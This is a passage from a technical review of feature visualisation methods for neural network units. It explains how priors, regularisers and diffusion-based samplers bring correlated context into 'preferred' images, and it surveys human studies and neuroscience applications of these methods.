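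For the two pixels with a correlation of 0.8 and the filter $(1, -0.5)$, a tilt of $\beta = 2$ gives a mean of $(1.2, 0.6)$. The inhibitory pixel is bright again, even though the inputs came from a generative procedure and not from averaging data. Single draws partly reveal the problem, because the second pixel still has a standard deviation of 1 and is dark in 27% of them, but it is bright in both the average and the most probable input.

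A larger $\beta$ lengthens the mean without changing its direction. Raising the unit's mean response to 2 takes $\beta = 4.44$ and moves the mean to $(2.67, 1.33)$, at a divergence of 4.4 from the prior. Moving the same Gaussian to $(1.6, -0.8)$, which has the shape of the filter, also gives a mean response of 2, but the divergence is 7.3. The tilt reaches a given mean response with the least divergence, so it makes the second coordinate positive even though the filter's is negative.

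Zhou and colleagues treat a collection of top-activating inputs as a cruder version of the exponential tilt, with a hard cut-off in place of the exponential. For a linear unit and Gaussian inputs, the top 1% diverge from the prior by 4.6, while a tilt with the same mean activity diverges by 3.6 and so stays closer to natural inputs. Both averages point along $Cw$. The spike-triggered average belongs to the same family, since it is the mean of the prior reweighted by the response $f(w \cdot x)$.

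The factor $C$ isn't peculiar to linear units either. *Features and dimensions*, on how flies see motion, uses an identity for Gaussian inputs with a mean of zero. For any smooth function $g$,

$$E[x\,g(x)] = C\,E[\nabla g(x)],$$

where $\nabla g$ lists how much $g$ changes with each part of the input. Setting $g(x) = e^{\beta s(x)}$ and dividing by $Z$ gives

$$E_q[x] = \beta\,C\,E_q[\nabla s(x)].$$

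For a nonlinear unit, a researcher would want to know the gradient $\nabla s$, because it describes which changes to the input raise the activity. In the mean of the tilted prior, the average gradient is multiplied by $C$, just as the filter of a linear unit is.

### How the prior changes a search

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe activation maximisation and sampling from the tilted prior as versions of one procedure that changes an image in small steps. Each step has up to three parts: a move that raises the unit's activity, a move towards more probable images, and some random noise. With all three, the procedure draws samples. Without the noise, it climbs to a mode, and without the move towards probable images, it treats all images as equally likely.

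For the two-pixel unit, searching without noise or a prior moves the image along the filter $(1, -0.5)$ for as long as the search continues. With the Gaussian prior, the search ends at $\beta Cw$. The strength of the prior affects the length of the final image but not its direction, so given enough steps, a weak prior distorts the direction as much as a strong one.

The number of steps affects the result. Starting from a blank image with $\beta = 2$ and a step size of 0.1, the image is $(0.2, -0.1)$ after one step and $(0.32, -0.13)$ after two. The second pixel turns positive at the eighth step, and the image then approaches $(1.2, 0.6)$. The contrast between the pixels settles quickly because the prior restricts it tightly, while their shared brightness keeps growing. Someone could therefore report that the second pixel inhibits the unit or that it excites the unit, depending on whether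 they stop early or let the search settle.

A penalty on the image's size has a different effect. Nguyen and colleagues note that such a penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on a blank image. It treats the pixels as uncorrelated, so on its own it leaves the answer along $w$. Adding it to the natural prior, with a strength $\mu$, puts the mode in the direction

$$(C^{-1} + \mu I)^{-1}w \;\propto\; \Big(C + \tfrac{1}{\mu}I\Big)^{-1}Cw.$$

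The right-hand side is the whitened average with $1/\mu$ added to every eigenvalue, which is the gentler form of regularised whitening. With $\mu = 5$ the constant is 0.2, and the two-pixel search ends in the direction $(0.6, -0.15)$, the same direction that the regularised correction of the average gave. A researcher who balances realism against image size makes the same tradeoff as a physiologist who regularises a receptive field.

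### When clamping and activation maximisation agree

Erhan and colleagues give an argument for why clamping and activation maximisation should sometimes give the same picture. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unit is on for an input $x$ is

$$p(h = 1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h = 1)\,p(h = 1)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose the inputs generated with the unit on are all nearly the same image, $x^{+}$, so their average is $x^{+}$. The right-hand side is then close to zero everywhere except near $x^{+}$, so $x^{+}$ is the input that makes the unit most likely to be on, which is approximately what activation maximisation looks for. This argument requires the inputs with the unit on to be concentrated relative to $p(x)$, an assumption that nonlinearities could easily break.

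For the average of the inputs that turn a unit on to be close to the input most likely to turn it on, those inputs must cluster much more narrowly than the data, even in directions where the data hardly vary. Suppose the data are the two correlated pixels, and a rare unit is on for inputs that cluster around $(1.2, 0.6)$ with the same variance in every direction. If that variance is 0.02, the unit is most likely to be on at $(1.24, 0.58)$, close to the average. If it is 0.18, the unit is most likely to be on at $(4, -2)$, where the second pixel has the opposite sign. Dividing by $p(x)$ favours inputs that are rare overall, and inputs with strong contrast are very rare because the variance of contrast in the data is only 0.2.

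In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the inputs with a unit on need not be concentrated at all. If $w$ lists the unit's weights to the layer below and $x$ is the activity of that layer, the equations of the machine imply

$$p(x \mid h = 1) \;\propto\; p(x \mid h = 0)\,e^{w \cdot x}.$$

Clamping the unit on therefore applies an exponential tilt to a prior, which is the distribution of inputs that the machine generates when the unit is off. If those inputs are roughly Gaussian with covariance $C$, turning the unit on shifts their mean by $Cw$ and leaves their covariance unchanged. Activation maximisation at a fixed input size gives an input along $w$, so the two methods give the same direction only where $Cw$ points along $w$, as it nearly does for whitened patches. This may partly explain why, as Erhan and colleagues describe, samples show whole digits while maximised images show parts of digits.

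### Whether the context belongs to the unit

For some neurons, the extra material seems to be part of what they respond to rather than a distortion. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) compared responses to images that have the statistics of natural textures with responses to noise images that lack them. In small patches, most neurons in the second visual area preferred the texture images only modestly, and the preference grew as the patches extended beyond the classical receptive field. An image that fills only the classical receptive field would understate what these neurons respond to.

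There is also a theoretical reason for a neuron to use context. *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics* (Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz, 2012) models neurons in primary visual cortex as recognising features in natural images. The surroundings influence the response to a target according to how strongly the two are statistically dependent. In this model, the neuron therefore uses the same co-occurrence that contaminates an average.

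Artificial networks can also rely on context, which sometimes leads to errors. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. The branches could have come from the image generator that the search used as a prior, so the network was also tested on a real photograph of a bird on a branch. It captioned the photograph correctly, but its caption still mentioned a bird after the bird was edited out, which suggests that the context was partly responsible for the output. An average of photographs with that caption would presumably have shown both bird and branch, without showing which one affected the caption.

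The context is necessary for some purposes. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines on 20 protein families and designed new sequences by turning hidden units up or down. A designer needs a complete protein, so the rest of the sequence has to suit the part that the chosen unit controls.

The opposite worry is that a pattern made with all other units at zero may never occur in nature. Drawing the other units independently has the same problem in a milder form. With the two latents correlated at 0.6 and the first clamped at 2, independent draws put the second below −1 in 16% of samples, while in the data this happens about 0.3% of the time when the first is at 2. The response of a nonlinear unit or a real neuron to such inputs may be a poor guide to how it normally works, so an experimenter who plays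 them to an animal could be studying the wrong range of inputs.

Natural inputs alone can't separate a unit's own contribution from that of the units that tend to be active with it. Träuble and colleagues give several reasons for wanting latents that can be changed separately, even when they never vary separately in the data. The correlation may change, as when a model trained on adults of one sex is applied to the other. One may also want to remove a correlation with a protected characteristic to make decisions fair. They also found that some of their models could handle combinations of factors missing from the training data, so leaving the natural distribution doesn't always produce meaningless results.

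A latent traversal keeps the context without averaging over it. It changes one latent in steps while holding the others at fixed values, which can come from encoding a real input. In a linear model, the difference between the outputs at two steps is a multiple of $\varphi_i$, whichever input supplied the other values. In a nonlinear model, the difference can vary with the input, and repeating the traversal for many inputs shows how much. But a traversal can't separate factors that the model mixed together in training. In traversals of the best of the 180 models, changing one latent changed both an object's size and the viewing angle.

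## Feature visualisation in image networks

Most units in image networks don't belong to a generative model, so there are no other latents to set to zero. Researchers get pictures of what such units respond to in three main ways. They show the dataset images that activate a unit most, search for an activating image under hand-made penalties, or generate one with a model that has learned what photographs look like. The last two are usually called feature visualisation.

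Write $s(x)$ for the unit's activity on image $x$. A dataset search picks the images with the highest $s(x)$ from a fixed collection. It leaves the images as they are, so every correlation in the collection remains. Optimisation looks among all possible images for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\,\big[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big],$$

where $R$ penalises whatever the researcher considers unnatural, such as strong contrast between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In an early version of the third practice, a network $G$ turns a code $h$ into an image, and the search changes only the code:

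$$h^{*} = \arg\max_h\,\big[\,s(G(h)) - \lambda\|h\|^2\,\big], \qquad x^{*} = G(h^{*}).$$

Since $G$ has learned to draw things that resemble photographs, it brings correlations back, as any natural-input prior does.

### Causes and correlates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made the standard argument for optimisation in *Feature Visualization*, writing that it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Their examples are units in GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. The dataset images for one unit show baseballs, but its optimised image suggests the unit may detect stripes. For another, the dataset images show animal faces and the optimised image suggests snouts.

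For a linear unit, the argument is correct if only the image's size is restricted, because the search then ends at the filter. In a deep network, the same kind of search mostly produces noise, which Olah and colleagues describe as images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit. They attribute these patterns partly to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard in the gradient. To get a recognisable picture, a researcher has to add assumptions about what images look like. According to Olah and colleagues, weak assumptions avoid misleading correlations but produce images less connected to how the network is used, while strong ones produce realistic images that may contain misleading correlations. They place dataset search at the strong end of this scale.

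Hand-made penalties are in the middle, and the two-pixel unit with the filter $(1, -0.5)$ shows what they do. Suppose the search maximises

$$w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

where the last term penalises differences between the pixels. With $\lambda = 0$, the best image is the filter. With $\lambda = 1$ it is $(0.5, 0)$, and with $\lambda = 4$ it is $(0.33, 0.17)$, which points in the same direction as the misleading average of correlated inputs. This search uses no dataset, but a preference for smooth images has the same effect as data in which neighbouring pixels are alike.

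Another common technique shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so that only patterns that survive the shift build up. For example, suppose a linear unit compares two adjacent pixels, with weights 1 and −1. Its weights become $(1/3, 0, 0, -1/3)$ when averaged over shifts of −1, 0 and 1 pixel. The picture then shows a contrast between pixels three apart, with nothing at the two pixels the unit uses.

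Olah and colleagues also change the coordinates in which the search takes place. They describe an image by its spatial frequencies, scaled so that all of them have equal energy in natural images, and they allow for correlations between colours that they measured in the training set. In the notation used for elliptical inputs, the image is $x = Sz$ with $SS^{\top} = C$, and the search changes $z$. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $S^{\top}w$, so each step changes the image by a multiple of

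$$SS^{\top}w = Cw.$$

As they point out, changing the coordinates doesn't move the maxima. But a linear unit has no maximum unless something limits the size of the image, so plain gradient ascent from a blank image would keep producing a picture of $Cw$ however long it ran. For a nonlinear unit with several maxima, the coordinates affect which one the search reaches.

The usual techniques therefore don't isolate causes at the level of neighbouring pixels. They probably isolate them better at the level of objects, because neither smoothness nor a frequency spectrum contains the information that snouts and eyes occur together. If eyes appear in an optimised image, they most likely come from the network.

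Even so, a single optimised image can mislead. For one unit, Olah and colleagues obtained what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond to the texture of fur. The real images from the dataset also suggested fur rather than a dog's head, since one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Olah and colleagues note that rewarding differences can also add unrelated details, such as eyes.

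Researchers can also build a network whose feature visualisations show arbitrary pictures unrelated to its responses to natural images. An optimised image is therefore weak evidence of what a unit responds to until someone checks it against real images.

### From generator networks to diffusion models

Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, started from an earlier method that used the second formula above. The method's generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from features extracted by another network. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced close-ups of one plant against a green background. These closely matched the nine photographs that activated the class unit most, and different starting points often led to the same picture. A strong learned prior can therefore produce images similar to those a dataset search would find,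 including the green background.

However, the generator could do more than copy its training images. It was trained only on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects, but it produced images of ballrooms and jail cells when the researchers paired it with a classifier of places.

To get more variety, they added a denoiser, a network $R$ that removes noise from images. The change it makes shows which direction leads to more probable images:

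$$R(x) - x \approx \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p(x),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise it was trained to remove. For the two pixels with a correlation of 0.8 and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the best denoiser turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0.95, 0.95)$ but $(1, -1)$ into $(0.67, -0.67)$. It removes a third of the contrast because contrast between these pixels is rare in the data and therefore looks like noise. When the researchers applied a denoiser directly to pixels, the images became blurry over time. Their best version worked on the generator's code and produced varied, often nearly photographic images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

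A diffusion model extends this idea to many levels of noise. It starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. *DEXTER* (2025) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, without examining its internals. The method searches for prompt words that produce images that activate a chosen unit. For a class unit, it maximises the logarithm of the class probability. Olah and colleagues had warned that a search can raise this probability by reducing the evidence for other classes, though they thought a strong generative prior would fix the problem. The images also include whatever Stable Diffusion associates with the chosen words.

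*VITAL* (2025) uses the dataset more explicitly. It adjusts an image so that the distribution of its features in the network matches that of 50 real images. It therefore also matches any context that those 50 images share.

### A hard cut or an exponential tilt

Zhou and colleagues treat all these practices as ways of choosing a distribution over images that activates the unit while staying as close as possible to natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If every image must drive the unit's activity above a threshold $m$, the solution is the natural distribution restricted to images that do so, which is what a dataset search samples from. If only the mean activity must reach $m$, the solution is the exponential tilt, with a strength $\beta$ that depends on $m$.

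Their first objection to the hard cut is that images crowd just above the threshold. The fraction within a small distance $\delta$ of it is about

$$\delta \cdot \frac{f(m)}{\int_m^{\infty} f(u)\,du},$$

where $f$ is the density of the unit's activity over natural images. Suppose the activity is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut keeps the top 0.1%. The threshold is then 3.09, and half of the images that pass it are below 3.29. About 29% are within 0.1 of the threshold. A tilt with the same mean activity puts only 4% in that range, but 39% of its images fall below the threshold altogether.

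Zhou and colleagues conclude that hard cuts tend to select images that barely activate the unit. That seems overstated for a strict cut, because even an image at the threshold in this example activates the unit more than 99.9% of natural images do. Crowding near the threshold is more of a problem when the cut is loose, or when the goal is to see how the unit's response changes with its activity.

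The second objection is that a hard cut is unstable. If the threshold rises slightly, the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is infinite, because the old one includes images that the new one rules out. A tilt changes smoothly. But an infinite divergence doesn't mean that the set of images changes much. Raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.10 removes only about 3% of them. In a simulation with two-dimensional inputs, Zhou and colleagues also measured how much probability moves when the target rises a little. The tilt was more stable, at 1.3% to 1.9% compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for the hard cut, but both changes were small.

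Tilting a finite dataset doesn't help much. With $\beta = 3.37$, the value that matches the top 0.1% in the Gaussian example, each increase of 1 in an image's activity multiplies its weight by 29, so a few extreme images can dominate, much as they do in a ranking.

Optimisation has a different problem. It returns only the single best image, and the most probable image in a distribution can look unlike any typical one. For example, the most probable frame of white noise is uniform grey, but television snow never looks like that.

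### The guided sampler

Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples from the tilted distribution, using a diffusion model as the prior. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, works as follows:

1. Start with an image $x_N$ of pure Gaussian noise.
2. At step $i$, use the diffusion model to estimate the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ from the noisy image $x_i$.
3. Combine $x_i$ with $\hat{x}_0$ and add a little fresh noise, which gives a slightly cleaner image $x'_{i-1}$. This is an ordinary diffusion step.
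4. Run the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ through the network under study, and compute how the unit's activity would change with each pixel of $x_i$.
5. Move the image in that direction, so that $x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The gradient in step 4 passes through the denoiser, and this is where the correlations enter the guidance. If the prior is Gaussian, the unit is linear, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the share of the noisy image's variance that comes from the finished image, the gradient is proportional to

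$$C\,\big(\bar{\alpha}\,C + (1-\bar{\alpha})I\big)^{-1}w.$$

This points along $Cw$ early on, when $\bar{\alpha}$ is near 0, and along $w$ near the end. For the two-pixel unit, with the push on the first pixel scaled to 1, the push on the second is 0.44 at $\bar{\alpha} = 0.1$, 0.13 at $\bar{\alpha} = 0.5$ and −0.34 at $\bar{\alpha} = 0.9$. So the sampler starts by brightening the second pixel, which inhibits the unit. The late pushes have the right sign, but the finished samples still average $\beta Cw$, because that is the mean of the sampler's target distribution.

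The sampler also makes an approximation in step 4, which uses a single estimate of the finished image. Exact sampling would average $e^{\beta s}$ over all the finished images that $x_i$ could still become. The approximation is exact for a linear unit and a Gaussian prior, but not in general. *REPA-G* (2026) notes that this kind of guidance doesn't exactly target the tilted distribution without further assumptions. For example, a feature that stays at zero for blurry early estimates gives no gradient there, even if some of the possible finished images would activate it.

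### Clearer pictures

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. They chose 100 features at random from those with high activations in a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which optimises an image while keeping the balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural images, and DiffExplainer, which searches over prompts. They tuned all three methods to reach about the same activity. Six raters (four people and two AI models) saw four images per feature and method without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, the raters described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4.

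| Method | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS scored clearly higher than the other two methods with every group, and the raters' descriptions of its images also varied least. This is good evidence that its images are easier to understand. The raters didn't score the top dataset images, though, so the test doesn't show whether EnergyDPS improves on the simplest practice, which is to look at those images.

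A clear image can still contain correlated context that the sampler did not remove, and that context can even make the image clearer. If a feature responds to branches and the prior adds a bird to each one, raters will agree on "a bird on a branch" and give the images a high score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

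Another of their experiments shows how much of an image can come from outside the unit. They guided the sampler with both the feature's activity and a score for how well the image matched a fixed text. Across four images, the activity stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the text score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed greatly. Many different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, so something other than the feature has to determine which one the viewer sees.

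### Which images help people predict a unit's activity

A more demanding test of a picture is whether it helps people predict the unit's response to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a unit in GoogLeNet more strongly. As a guide, participants saw either photographs or images optimised by the method of Olah and colleagues, which activated the unit very strongly or very weakly.

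In the first experiment, ten participants were 92% accurate with photographs and 82% accurate with optimised images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Even with a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy was higher with photographs (73%) than with optimised images (64%).

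This result is weaker evidence against optimisation than it seems, because participants could do well at the task by knowing the context in which a feature usually appears. The two photographs they judged came from the same kind of collection as the reference photographs. Someone who wrongly believed that a stripe unit detects baseballs would still pick the right photograph whenever it showed a baseball. Borowski and colleagues defend the design on the grounds that people mostly want to understand how networks respond to natural inputs. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but the test can't show whether participants have identified the feature that activates the unit or one that usually appears alongside it.

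In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for every network. For two of the networks, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activity. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were optimised images. People seem to have learned about the extremes of a unit's range from the references, but little about the rest.

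The accuracy figures are probably too high as well. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer by comparing it with the weakly activating references. This strategy can't explain all of the advantage of photographs, because photographs also gave higher accuracy when participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

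In their main study, Colin and colleagues used tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in the photographs it was active. They then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 participants and features from six networks. For DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, participants were the most confident in their descriptions but the least accurate in their clicks. A high clarity score may therefore reflect confidence more than understanding.

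### Testing the cause directly

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing the claim of Olah and colleagues in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. The square was placed where it reduced the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If optimised images isolate causes, people who see them should do better than people who see photographs instead.

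Each condition had 50 online participants. Two of the researchers also took the test, as experts who knew the design.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside the key patch | 66% | 70% |

Optimised images had no advantage over photographs, and showing both kinds together didn't help either. Having reference images was only slightly better than having none. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, scored 63%.

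The result counts against the claim that optimised images help people understand causes better. It is weaker evidence about whether the images contain information about the causes, since people may fail to use it. The square was large and had a fixed shape, so it could cover a snout and an eye at once. Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activity, which suggests that many trials were hard because the two squares had similar effects.

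### Preferred images for brain regions

Researchers now apply the same methods to the brain, using a trained network in place of the neurons. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) recorded brain activity with functional MRI while people watched film clips. They predicted the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, as a weighted sum of about 78,000 features from an image network. They then optimised images to raise the predicted response. Images for face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene-selective regions looked like streets and buildings.

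Two people also viewed images optimised for five brain regions while in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images optimised for them, though the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and one region for the other. Images made from four people's data also worked in four other people. These results strongly support the images as a whole, because the responses came from real brains.

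A generated image may include parts that don't affect the voxel's response. The weights come from regularised regression on natural films, and when two features always rise and fall together, this kind of regression gives them equal weight even if only one drives the voxel. The image generated for a region that responds only to eyes could therefore include a mouth. Showing the eyes and the mouth separately would reveal which of them the region responds to.

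Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, use a learned prior. They train a model to place descriptions of images that excite a brain region around one point and descriptions of images that suppress it around another. To make a preferred image, they move a photograph's description towards the exciting point and pass the result to a diffusion model. The exciting point works much like an average of exciting inputs, so it probably includes whatever usually appears alongside the cause of the excitation. Their method suppressed predicted activity more than a recent method did in all seven regions, and raised it more in three. They tested the images only on a model of the brain and warn that biases in the image generator may carry over.

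Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, described the preferences of individual neurons in words. For each of 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, they ran 1.2 million photographs through a network that predicts the neuron's response. They gave a language model captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating photographs, and it produced a description of what the neuron prefers. An image generator then made new pictures from the description. In visual area V4, these pictures raised the predicted response above the 95th percentile for 96.1% of neurons, compared with about 10% for random photographs.

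The new pictures show that the descriptions contain enough to excite the model neurons. But a description can also include irrelevant details and still pass this test. If a neuron responds to curved edges and the description is "orange fruit with curved edges", the generator will draw the fruit and the neuron will respond to its edges. Lad and colleagues could check for irrelevant details by removing one element of a description at a time and generating new pictures.

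### Features inside a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) make the best recent case for optimisation in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, which visualises features of Stable Diffusion. Optimising from random noise produced only more noise, so they generated a starting image by adding the feature's decoder weights to the network's activity, then optimised that image to activate the feature. The starting image reflects what the feature adds to the network's activity, while optimisation moves the image towards what activates the feature, so the finished image could mix the two.

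For one feature, the optimised images consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset images for this feature had a similar diagonal layout but no common object or texture, so a viewer could easily miss what they shared. Images made with the decoder weights alone showed no consistent diagonal, so the diagonal probably came from the search.

The feature's activity reached 10.6, though, compared with 3 to 4 in normal use, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye. A simple check would be to mirror the dataset images from left to right. This keeps their objects and textures but reverses the diagonal, so the feature's activity should fall.

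### Removing and adding context

Photographs and optimised images are still worth showing together, because a disagreement between them suggests what to test. A useful display would contain photographs from the whole range of the unit's activity and several optimised images made with weak penalties from different starting points. Borowski and colleagues found that weakly activating images also help. Images from a learned prior are easier to read, and a researcher can compare them with unguided samples made from the same noise. Whatever appears in both comes from the prior alone. But in the Gaussian case, the difference between guided and unguided samples is still $\beta Cw$, so this comparison doesn't remove correlated context.

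Heatmaps show which parts of a photograph affect a unit's activity, which none of these pictures does. Colin and colleagues made theirs with a method called RISE, which covers random parts of a photograph many times and averages the masks, weighted by the unit's activity. This is reverse correlation again, with masks that the researcher controls. Suppose a unit responds only to snouts, and each part of a dog's face is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other parts. In the weighted average, the snout is visible 100% of the time and the eyes 50%, the same as the irrelevant background. In the top dataset images, the snout and eyes would both be visible nearly every time.

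To find out how two parts work together, a researcher has to test all four combinations. The table gives the activity of four imaginary units for a photograph of a dog.

| Unit responds to | Snout and eyes visible | Only snout visible | Only eyes visible | Neither visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snouts | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Snouts together with eyes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snouts or eyes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
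| Fur | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Covering only the eyes leaves three of the four units at 10, so that test alone can't tell them apart. The second unit also shows that context can be part of the cause. A researcher can then add the suspected cause to photographs where it rarely occurs, for example by adding a snout to a kitchen scene. If the activity still rises, the usual surroundings aren't necessary.

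Covering parts of an image can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the stripes on a baseball and the baseball itself. That requires images that have one property without the other, such as a striped shirt or a plain white ball. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires controlled experiments of this kind for any explanation of a vision model. These experiments show what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects the rest of the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that coherent top-activating images don't by themselves show that a feature influences what the model does.

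Covering part of an image with a grey square can mislead, because the unit may respond to the square's own edges or colour. The same square should therefore also be placed over an unimportant part of the image as a control. Filling the gap with a generative model looks more natural, but the model may put back the feature that was removed. If a dog's face is missing its snout, for example, the model will probably draw one.
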